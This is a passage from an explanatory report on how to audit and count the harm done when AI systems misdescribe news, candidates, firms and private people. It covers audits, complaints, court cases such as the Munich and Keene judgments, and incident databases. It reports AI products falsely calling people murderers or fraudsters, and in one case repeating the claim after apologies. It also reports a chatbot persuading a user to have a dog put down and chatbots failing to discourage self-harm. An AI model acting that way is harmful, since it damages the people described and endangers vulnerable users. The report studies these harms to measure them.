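The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Some of this spread may come from some journalists rating more strictly than others. A spread this wide suggests, very roughly, a correlation of 0.04 between answers rated by the same broadcaster. With about 118 answers per set of ratings, even this small correlation produces a design effect of around 5.7. The 2,709 answers then carry as much information as about 480 independent ones, which widens the margin of error on the 45% from 1.9 points to about 4.5.

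The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. According to DW, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content in that test introduced factual errors. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. This drop is too large to be chance alone, given 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other, unless the answers are strongly correlated. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The comparison shows a general direction at best, because the BBC changed the questions and moved from paid to free versions of some of the assistants.

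### Missing credit and false description

An AI system can also use a newsroom's work without naming the newsroom, which may lose readers and income as a result. An audit has to count this uncredited use separately from misdescription, because the answer makes no false statement about the newsroom.

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), from McGill University, mainly measured how often AI answers fail to credit news sources. The researchers turned 2,267 Canadian news stories into questions and put them to two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with web search off, which produced 18,134 answers. Among answers that showed at least some knowledge of a story from before the model's training cutoff, 92% named no source of any kind. The researchers then turned web search on for four of the models and asked about 140 recent articles. Of these answers, 52% linked to a Canadian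 news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source.

In the same audit, 51% of the answers that covered an article's distinctive reporting diverged from the article. This is not an error rate, because an answer would also count as diverging if it correctly summarised a different article about the same event.

The audit found false descriptions, mostly of the organisations in the news. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates steady in June 2024, when the bank had cut them. GPT-5-mini gave a substantive answer on 72% of stories from after its training cutoff, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate, or about half of all its answers on such stories. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a substantive answer on only 7% of stories from after its own cutoff. These figures would probably be much lower with web search on.

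AI models also rated the answers, since there were too many to rate by hand. Two models from different companies agreed well on whether an answer credited a source (kappa 0.85), but only moderately on whether it was accurate (kappa about 0.5). People would therefore need to check many more of the ratings in an automated audit of misdescription than in one of missing credit.

### Audits of politicians, companies and private people

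The audit that Gardner describes covers every candidate in 63 close US races in 2026. By late October, its researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products, including Google's AI Overviews. They asked about the candidates' backgrounds and controversies, likely winners, and voting rules. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Both figures include answers about voting rules, so neither is an error rate for statements about candidates.

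Error rates vary widely across election audits. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections, compared with the 5.1% that Gardner reports and the 12% that de la Fuente and colleagues found in English. The three audits used different questions, systems and definitions of an error, so the gap is weak evidence of whether AI answers got better or worse.

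A high error rate in a headline may also measure something other than errors about people. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports on a Washington Post test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, under the words "A nearly 48-percent error rate". That figure is how often chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address. Chatbots also misdescribed candidates, and one said that people in Wyoming's municipal races were running for federal office. The article gives no rate for misdescribed candidates.

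Omissions can also harm candidates. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI in six states, found that answers to questions about candidates were often incomplete. Coders will notice a missing candidate only if the ground truth lists everyone running.

Audits of answers about ordinary companies are hard to find, but an evaluator could adapt the design of *OneShield* (2025). Its developers wrote 20 neutral questions, such as who a company's chief executive is, and collected the answers from Wikipedia for 100 of the largest companies. They used the resulting 2,000 items to test a program that detects false statements, and it was right 87.5% of the time. The test did not measure how often chatbots make false statements about companies, and Wikipedia would be of little use for checking answers about a small business such as a local roofing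 firm.

The most careful checking of answers about private individuals comes from a privacy study, *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examined how much a stranger could find out about somebody with AI. The researchers picked 30 first authors at random from a recent computer science conference, emailed them for consent, and gave each AI system only a person's name and main affiliation. Human reviewers then checked every fact the systems returned. They counted a fact as accurate only if it was true and explicitly about the right person, so a true fact about a namesake was an error. They also removed duplicates, discarded vague entries, and checked that each web address worked and matched the person.

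Accuracy varied widely between AI tools with web search. With search alone, 71% of the facts from OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 53% from Perplexity and 3% from DeepSeek V3. With search and extended reasoning, GPT-4o reached 92%. Meta AI's research tool returned an average of 18 facts per person, but less than 1% were accurate. All of these models are now old. The researchers were also concerned about the accurate facts, because they threaten privacy. The study did not rate how damaging the inaccurate facts were, and those are the ones that matter for an audit of misdescription.

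Chen and colleagues chose academics because their many reliable public records make facts easier to verify. Bridgman and Owen selected each day's most widely covered stories, and the EBU and BBC chose questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something. These choices are practical, but they favour subjects that AI systems should find easy. Error rates for a plumber or a care worker could be much higher. By contrast, De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and controversies, so their rates may be too high for the country as a whole.

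### Objections and how to design around them

Critics can object that leading questions inflate error rates, and there is evidence for this beyond the invented events in *PhantomBench*. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) audited commercial models on closed subjects such as films. Many of the models made false statements when the question nudged them towards one, though Claude was notably less susceptible. Leading questions don't always have this effect. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked questions that assumed a false or misleading claim about elections, no model affirmed the claim more than 4% of the time. But those claims were well known, and models may be worse at rejecting a false claim about a firm that nobody has written about.

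An audit should report error rates for neutral and leading questions separately, and weight them by how often people ask each kind when combining them. Suppose a system misdescribes firms in 1% of answers to neutral questions and 10% of answers to leading ones. An audit with equal numbers of both would report 5.5%. If only 2% of real questions are leading, the error rate across real questions is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 1.2%. Leading questions still belong in the audit, because somebody who has heard a rumour about a firm may well ask one. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) gives a template for writing them, in which each question links a named politician to a fake controversy in words a local resident might use.

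A second difficulty is that many audits do not test the product readers use. Researchers often use the direct access to models that developers sell for use in other software, because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models this way and acknowledge that the consumer apps may have different instructions and safeguards. Bridgman and Owen put five of their questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude with search off. The answers were typically three to five times longer than those from direct access. When asked about one story from after the training cutoff, both companies' flagship models declined to answer through direct access, but both consumer products gave detailed accounts.

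It is best to ask every question through the consumer product. If that is too slow, the evaluator can ask them all through direct access to the model, ask a random subset through the product as well, and use that subset to adjust the result. Suppose direct access gives a misdescription rate of 4% over 10,000 answers. On 500 questions put to both, the product produces 30 misdescriptions and direct access produces 20. The adjusted estimate for the product is 4% × 30/20 = 6%, with a wide margin of error because the adjustment rests on so few misdescriptions.

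Results also go out of date, because a developer may replace a model before an audit of it is published. ChatGPT's free version, for example, had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the EBU and BBC published their report in October 2025. Evaluators should therefore repeat the audit with the same subjects and questions, recording the date and, where possible, the model version of every answer. Keeping the same subjects makes changes easier to detect, because differences between subjects largely cancel out. Evaluators should also add some new subjects each time, in case developers have corrected the answers about the old ones. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

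Collecting answers automatically can be cheap. Bridgman and Owen spent about $252 on access to the models, including the automated rating, and collected all their answers in two days. Human checking is the expensive part, since a single answer could take several hours, according to journalists in the EBU and BBC study. An evaluator could save money by having an AI model flag answers that seem to contradict the ground truth, then having people check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to estimate how many errors the model missed.

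Audits of private people raise the hardest problem, because the evaluator has to collect personal facts to check the answers and may end up with a file of false accusations against named people. *When the Text Is Silent* avoided part of this problem by using only public figures and invented names, and it checked the invented names against the database Wikidata to exclude notable people. An invented name can still belong to a private person, and testing these two groups doesn't show how a system describes real people who are little known.

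With people's consent, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, an evaluator can include private individuals and ask them for documents that no public register holds. But people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. For example, someone with a criminal record may be less willing to join a study about false accusations. For licensed trades, the evaluator can reduce this bias by checking everyone in the sample only on facts in a public register, such as whether a licence is valid.

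Publishing the raw answers could spread the falsehoods the audit found. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) comes with a public set of AI-written biographies and a warning that they contain false claims about real people. A search engine or a future model might pick up the claims without the warning. An auditor can publish the rates and the questions, with names removed, and give the full answers only to researchers who agree to keep them confidential. The people in the sample should get the answers about themselves, which they would not otherwise see.

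## Finding cases through complaints and lawsuits

A complaint starts with an error somebody has already noticed, often in an answer to a question an auditor would not have thought to ask. But complaints are a very uneven sample of the harm, so an evaluator has to understand how cases get into the record before drawing conclusions from how many there are.

### How people find out

Several of the known complainants learned from somebody else that an AI had misdescribed them. MacIsaac heard from the First Nation that cancelled his concert. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, quotes a passage from Starbuck's complaint in which a woman asks if she can pose an "embarrassing question". A stranger choosing between two roofers has no reason to ask either of them about what an AI said, so a misdescribed roofer may never find out.

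Other people find out by looking themselves up. Dawn reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, wanted to see whether ChatGPT had any information about him, and it described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third.

Searching for one's own name is a weak check, because it shows one answer to one wording, and few people would think to add "fraud" to their name. Google's autocomplete can supply other wordings. In the Munich case described below, it suggested the German word for "fraud scheme" after the publisher's name. A business can type in its own name and look up every suggestion.

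Journalists who call to check a claim can also alert its subject, but they are unusual readers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 case in the US state of Georgia, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document. The journalist had received fictional answers before and had seen several warnings. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in that position could not have taken the answer as fact. For this reader, *r* in the expected loss formula was close to zero.

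### Why most harms never become complaints

A harmed firm's case appears in a record only if the firm notices that something is wrong, traces the problem to an AI answer, saves a copy of it, finds somebody who accepts complaints, and persists until they deal with it.

As an invented example, suppose that 20% of harmed firms notice the harm, 50% of those trace it to an AI answer, 50% of those save a copy of the answer, 60% of those find somewhere to complain, and 50% of those persist with the complaint. Only 1.5% of harmed firms, or 15 in every 1,000, would end up in the record.

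The steps also change the mix of cases. Suppose the 1.5% applies to firms harmed by wrong opening hours, and that firms harmed by a false fraud accusation are one and a half times as likely to get through each step. About 11.4% of them then reach the record. If both errors harm the same number of firms, 88% of the complaints will be about fraud accusations. An evaluator who relied on the complaints alone would wrongly conclude that incorrect opening hours harm far fewer firms.

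AI answers are easy to record badly because they may change within an hour. A good record contains the exact question, the date, the whole page (not just the offending sentence) and copies of the pages the answer cites. It should also include the searches that returned nothing false. Without those, an evaluator cannot tell whether the system misdescribed the subject in three answers out of four or three out of 300.

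### Where to complain

| Channel | Who can use it | What it can achieve | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's feedback form | Anyone who sees the answer | The provider may change the answer | Usually nothing |
| Legal removal request | The subject or its lawyer | The provider may remove the answer, and can no longer say it did not know | Usually nothing, unless the dispute goes to court |
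| Data-protection complaint | In the EU, individuals but not companies | A regulator can order a correction or impose a fine | The complaint, if the complainant publishes it, and any published decision |
| Lawsuit | Anyone with a legal claim and enough money | A court can forbid the statement or award damages | Often the exact answers, their dates and the provider's defence |

Feedback forms probably collect the most cases because they cost almost nothing to use. They could also be the most informative, since the provider can check its logs to see how many other people received the reported answer. But the provider keeps both the reports and the logs. Lawsuits produce the best public evidence about a single case, but they over-represent people who can afford a lawyer and errors serious enough to sue over.

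### A data-protection complaint with no outcome yet

On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority. The complaint relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, which requires personal data to be accurate. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model to eliminate inaccurate results.

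The false story included real details of Holmen's life, which would have made it more convincing to anyone who knew him. According to Dawn, he was most frightened by "the fact that someone could read this output and believe it is true". There is no public evidence that anyone else received the story before he made it public, but his complaint doesn't depend on that because it is about the accuracy of the data. Data-protection complaints can therefore record a false description of someone before it has harmed them.

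They can also take a long time. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after the filing. The Irish data protection authority had taken over as the lead regulator, and its June 2025 update was the last entry.

A regulator's decision may also be overturned. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the €15 million fine that Italy had imposed on OpenAI for several GDPR violations. An evaluator who counted only complaints that a regulator had upheld would miss Holmen's case, so it is better to record the complaint, the evidence and the outcome separately.

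### The Munich judgment

The evidence in the Munich case is much more detailed, because the judgment contains an unusually clear record of the claims in the AI Overviews and when they appeared. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court, granted a publisher and its subsidiary an interim injunction against Google (case 26 O 869/26).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | A search for the publisher's name and "Betrugsmasche" (fraud scheme) returns an Overview that begins with "Yes" and describes the publisher as known for dubious business practices |
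| 26 January | Another search returns a different Overview, which also begins with "Yes" and contains new accusations |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyers send Google a legal warning. Google replies that it cannot process complaints at that email address, and the lawyers resubmit the complaint through an online form |
| 10 February | A search returns an Overview that is similar in its main points |
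| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| 23 April | The court holds a hearing |
| 28 May | The court grants most of the injunction |

The accusations changed from one search to the next. The first Overview described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and the second described unexpected bills after phone calls, but both linked the publisher to another company with a similar name. An evaluator who searched the second Overview for sentences from the first might have concluded that the error was gone. It is better to score whether an answer links the publisher to the wrong company, whatever the accusation.

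Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning about the other company. The court found that the warning did not mention the publishers and none of the linked pages connected them with the other company. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered no evidence of one. The publishers also submitted emails with the Overviews attached and a printout of a whole page of search results, which persuaded the court that Google had shown these answers.

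Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and would be liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation. It also pointed to bad reviews and forum posts where customers complained about paid subscriptions that never arrived, unjustified payment demands and changes of name. The court replied that Google had put together a new statement of its own that went beyond the linked pages. It added that the reviews did not prove their own claims and that none described customers who had subscribed unknowingly.

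The court's findings vary in strength. The evidence that the Overviews conflated two companies is strong. For several other claims, such as that the publishers ignored letters, the court put the burden of proof on Google and treated the claims as false because Google could not support them. This rule is reasonable in a dispute about reputation, but an auditor would have to mark these claims as unverifiable.

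The court rejected two parts of the request. The first concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging in itself, so the publishers had to prove it false, but their sworn statement did not address it. The second concerned a claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means. The court found this claim in neither Overview, although the first Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost those words. Complainants should therefore identify the sentence that makes each claim and the evidence against it.

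By the time of the judgment, Google was showing a different Overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

The injunction forbids Google from repeating the claims but awards no damages, and the publishers did not have to show that they had lost any customers. The judgment is therefore good evidence of a misdescription, but it does not show how many people saw it or what it cost.

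The legal position is also unsettled. Google called the errors "specific and narrow", disagreed with the judgment and planned to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. No decision on the appeal was public by early December 2026. In early June, a Berlin court took the opposite view and treated AI Overviews as a "new search result format", according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. The number of successful lawsuits therefore depends partly on which court hears them. If Google wins its appeal because the Overviews were not legally its own statements, that will not change the fact that they were wrong about the publishers.

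### False statements after a complaint

In the US case *Keene v. Google*, James Keene alleges that false statements continued for more than a year after he first complained. Keene, an author and television producer, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997. He later helped the FBI gather evidence against the suspected serial killer Larry Hall in return for a pardon, and his conviction was expunged.

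According to the court's summary of Keene's allegations, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), at least four AI Overviews made false claims about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025, including that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. These claims seem to conflate Keene with Hall. Three of the Overviews answered a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth", and the fourth answered "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Both questions are neutral, unlike the one in Munich, so the false claims cannot be explained by users searching for a scandal. All four Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claims.

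Keene says he complained on 27 May, on 31 May and after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time. On 14 September 2026, a federal court in Illinois let him proceed with his claims about three of the four Overviews. The fourth Overview described him as convicted of drug trafficking.

The ruling does not establish that any of this happened, because at this stage the court has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. One disputed fact is whether readers saw a warning. Google says all AI Overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes". Keene's side says the notice did not appear in his lawyer's test searches. A capture of the whole page at the time would probably have settled this.

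Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), it alleges that an Overview on 15 June 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, the same claim he had complained about a year earlier. It also alleges that an Overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint.

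If the dates are right, an apology and a few searches without the error are poor evidence that it is gone. But the filing does not show how often the error came back, because Bot Mutiny's account lists only bad answers, not the total number of searches. Keene also has a legal reason to look for bad answers, because false statements made after a warning help him prove his case. Bot Mutiny reports that the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he has to prove that Google knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true.

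### Turning a complaint into a test

Evaluators can use a single complaint to look for the same fault elsewhere. They start by repeating the original question, with the same wording, language and product. One answer without the error does not refute the complaint. If the system makes the error in 30% of answers, five answers in a row will all be free of it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Evaluators need nine answers to bring the chance of missing the error below 5%, or 59 if the error occurs in only 5% of answers. These numbers assume independent answers, so evaluators should spread the questions over several days.

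Next, the evaluator varies the wording of the query. In the Munich case, the variants could include the publisher's name alone, its name followed by "reviews", and a question about how to cancel a subscription. If the error appears when the query contains no accusing word, many more ordinary readers might see it.

The evaluator then tests similar subjects, such as other firms whose names resemble that of a company with a bad record, even if they haven't complained or noticed anything wrong. The evaluator can also check automatically whether the pages an answer cites mention the subject. This check would have flagged the law firm's warning in the Munich case, where the court noted that Google could compare its Overviews with their source pages.

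After the provider makes a correction, the evaluator repeats all the questions, including some the provider has not seen. Suppose the error appeared in 12 of 40 answers to the reported question and 10 of 40 answers to the unseen ones. If the counts after the correction are 0 and 9, the provider has probably blocked one phrase without fixing the conflation. The evaluator should also ask about the company that the warning was really about, because a correction that also removes true warnings would protect the publisher but leave that company's customers unwarned.

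Finally, the evaluator repeats the test, perhaps weekly for a month and then monthly, and also whenever the provider changes the model. Even 30 answers without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 10%, by the rule of three. Testing some similar subjects for which the provider has made no correction also helps. If their error rates fall too, the improvement may have come from a new model or from changes on the web.

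### Estimating how many cases nobody found

Complaints and audits each miss many cases, but researchers can estimate the total from the overlap between them. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, a case is a subject that a particular system misdescribes during a particular period.

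Suppose that evaluators confirm 60 cases from complaints and find 40 in an audit, and that 6 cases are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The complaints include 6 of the audit's 40 cases, or 15%. If they also include 15% of all cases, then 60 is 15% of the total, and the total is 400. In general, with *n*₁ cases on one list, *n*₂ on the other and *m* on both, the estimate is:

**N̂ = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 40 / 6 = 400**

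*N̂* is the estimated total number of cases, while *N* in the expected loss formula is the number of questions. The two lists together contain 94 different cases, so about 306 would be on neither.

This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it is infinite when there is no overlap. Chapman's correction reduces the problem:

**N̂ = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 7 − 1 ≈ 356**

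The standard error is about 108, which gives a rough 95% range of 144 to 568. If the evaluators failed to recognise two of the shared cases, perhaps because a firm trades under two names, the overlap would fall to 4 and the corrected estimate would rise to 499.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same population over the same period, that every case on them is real, and that the evaluators match cases correctly. It also assumes that being on one list does not make a case more or less likely to be on the other. This last assumption is the hardest to meet, because prominent subjects are more likely to hear about an error and complain, and auditors are also more likely to include them. The table shows what could happen if the true number of cases were 720.

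| Subjects | Real cases | In complaints | In audit | In both | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 120 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 120 |
| Little-known | 600 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 600 |
| All together | 720 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 400 |

The combined lists are the same as before, but the estimate of 400 leaves out almost half of the 720 cases. If the lists were independent, about 3.3 cases would appear on both (720 × 60/720 × 40/720). Prominent subjects raise the overlap to 6, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Estimating each group separately removes the bias in this example, but real evaluators would need much longer lists, because an estimate of 600 based on one shared case is almost worthless.

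The estimate can also be too high. If a provider corrects an answer after a complaint, a later audit will not find the error, so the two lists overlap less and the estimate rises. The same happens if most complaints come from private people and the audit covers only licensed firms. Evaluators can reduce these problems by limiting both lists to the same kinds of subjects and running the audit during the months when the complaints arrive.

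### How often people report side effects of drugs

Complaint systems can miss most cases of harm, as studies of drug side effects have found. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to a regulator, and researchers can compare those reports with the side effects they find by following patients closely. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median study found that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

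If people reported misdescriptions at the median rate for side effects, 6%, then 60 complaints would represent 1,000 cases. At the ends of the middle range, about 18% and 2%, they would represent about 330 and 3,000 cases. These figures show how much the total depends on the reporting rate, but they are not an estimate for AI answers. The rate for AI answers may well be lower, because a patient knows which drug they took and can ask a doctor about a rash, while the subject of an AI answer usually knows neither the question nor the answer. But someone whom an AI system falsely calls a murderer has a strong reason to complain if they find out.

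Evaluators could directly measure how often people and firms report false answers about themselves. When an audit finds such answers, evaluators can send them to the person or firm concerned and ask whether they already knew, how they found out, and whether they complained to anyone.

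## Why incident databases record few of these harms

*Incident databases* are public collections of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They bring together some of the scattered complaints, court rulings and news stories about AI errors. The idea comes from aviation, where shared accident records helped make flying safer. The three best-known databases hold thousands of entries, but they are unlikely to record an ordinary error that makes a business lose a customer.

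### How the databases collect and define incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository depend on people to submit cases and editors to review them. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news automatically.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. AIAAIC's definition begins with "a sudden known or unknown event" (quoted in Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*). The OECD gives its definition in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

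| Database | Source of entries | Who decides | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Human editors | A sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
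| OECD monitor | News articles, collected automatically | Language models | An event or series of events that harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |

The OECD monitor starts with news articles that a service has grouped by event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated events. The models then check the individual articles in the same way. As of September 2025, the monitor processed about 1,000 groups a day and kept a few dozen at most. The OECD was planning to add court rulings, which could bring in cases like the Munich judgment even without press coverage.

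*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID listed 1,460 incidents when the OECD monitor listed 9,218. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the AIID's submissions. Most of them submit stories they come across, though some also search for cases.

### Why a lost customer rarely becomes an entry

AIID editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether AI was identifiably involved, whether it helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a near miss, and whether at least one source supports the account. MacIsaac's cancelled concert easily meets all five criteria, with a date, a named product, a lost booking and a public apology from the organisation that cancelled.

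If a chatbot falsely tells 200 people that a roofing firm settled a fraud complaint, and this lowers the share who hire the firm from 30% to 20%, the firm loses 20 jobs. Of the 160 people who did not hire it, 140 would have gone elsewhere anyway, and nobody can tell which 20 would have hired it. Atherton and McGregor suggest a practical test of causation: whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. For each of the 160 people taken alone, the answer is yes, since only one in eight changed their mind because of the chatbot. The test works well for a cancelled concert, but here it rules out all 160 cases when they are judged one at a time, even though the chatbot caused 20 of them.

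AIID editors also accept "a traceable series of occurrences", so the firm's bad year could in principle be one incident. A source must establish that AI was involved, but it doesn't have to identify the exact model. Such a source is hard to get, because somebody has to trace the lost jobs to the chatbot and publish an account that editors can cite. A small firm has good reason not to publicise a fraud accusation, even a false one.

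Editors count a false answer as an incident only if it has a consequence, such as somebody relying on it or suffering psychological injury. Holmen's case would probably have to qualify through his own distress, since nobody else is known to have relied on the false story.

Audits don't add incidents either. The AIID lists studies that report a pattern without identifying individual cases as *issues*, a separate category for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that did not fit the "eventy" definition of an incident. If an audit found that a chatbot misdescribes 5% of roofing firms, the AIID would probably list one issue and no incidents.

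### Third parties appear mostly as victims of misuse

Incident databases do record harm to people who never used the AI system. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Most harmed people or groups who had not directly and intentionally used the system.

The researchers combined the AIID and AIAAIC, and left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and its definition is broader. Two of them trained on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two harmed groups, up to two kinds of harm and every contributing failure. Where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed that it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though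 the decision had been wrong.

The table shows the four most common failures. One incident can involve several.

| Failure | Incidents | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud or impersonation | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as replacing human artists | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11% |

When a recorded incident harmed people who had not used the system, the most common failure was malicious use or undisclosed or unwelcome use. Hallucination was the most common failure in recorded incidents that harmed users or the companies that built or deployed the system. This does not mean that hallucinations mostly harm users.

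One likely reason is that the subject of an ordinary false answer has less chance of finding out about it than a user or a deepfake victim does. Users often find out. When a lawyer cites cases that a chatbot invented, for example, a judge or the other side can look them up, and false material in court accounts for many of the recorded hallucinations. Deepfake victims often find out because copies circulate. If the researchers applied their definition of hallucination consistently, at most 56 of the 499 incidents can involve an ordinary false answer about a third party, and those 56 include the invented court cases. The databases do record harm to third parties, but they are poor at recording it when it comes from a wrong answer to an honest question.

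Surprisingly, reputational harm was the only category that tended to fall on users and companies. This may be partly because the researchers coded defamatory impersonations as harm to autonomy.

The method may also have biased the main finding towards third parties. When an incident caused more than two kinds of harm, the researchers kept the two most severe. Severity depended partly on the size of the harmed group, which favours communities and society over a single user. An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but the earlier study also used language models to classify the incidents, so method could explain some of the difference.

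### What the number of entries can show

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on harm. A count depends on how often a system does harm, how many people use it and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Even a complaint that gets past the obstacles described earlier is counted only if it reaches a database and fits that database's definition of an incident.

Their worked example is conversations in which US users bring up suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. The OECD monitor contained 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about the problem, the researchers had three individual cases. Using OpenAI's published figures and several assumptions, they estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place that year.

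The estimate is probably too high, because it takes failure rates from conversations that OpenAI selected as challenging and applies them to all conversations about self-harm. Even if it were 100 times too high, there would still have been 40,000 conversations, compared with three recorded cases. Most of those conversations presumably led to no injury that a newspaper could report. False answers about businesses give newspapers even less to report.

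Counts can also mislead about trends. The number of individual cases in the OECD monitor rose from one in 2024 to three in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated share of relevant conversations in which the chatbot responded badly fell from about 60% to 33%, because use grew faster than harm. The researchers are not confident of this improvement, which they used their model to estimate as 59% probable.

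The number of incidents in a database is a lower bound only if the incidents are real and each is counted only once. The AIID records allegations without deciding whether they are correct. The OECD monitor is likely to count articles published more than four days after an event as a new event, so a long lawsuit such as Keene's could produce several entries. Errors that get no news coverage produce no entries, however many there are.

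News coverage also favours some cases over others. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Coverage may also depend on novelty. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of coverage. News outlets reported in 2025 that a chatbot had falsely called a man a murderer, but they may not report the hundredth similar case.

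Incident records usually lack the provider's account. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that only 5.8% of new AIID incidents had an official response since the database began recording responses in 2023. Without a response, an evaluator seldom learns how many people saw a false answer. A reported response is weak evidence that the provider fixed the error. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), who classified such responses in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, caution that some are only announcements.

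Companies' reports to investors do not supply the missing records. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 incidents, merged from the three databases, with filings to the US securities regulator. Listed companies must disclose the risks a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event. In half of these, the company never disclosed that type of risk, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. One undisclosed type of risk involved changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

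Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. A false answer about a roofing firm would probably count as a system failure, but the 67% doesn't show that filings report such cases, because a general warning that AI output may be inaccurate can be enough for a match. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, which identifies neither a false answer nor anyone it harmed.

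### What the law requires providers to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would not require a provider to report a damaging false answer about an ordinary business or person. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. The laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Those categories don't include falsely accusing a roofer of fraud or a private person of murder.

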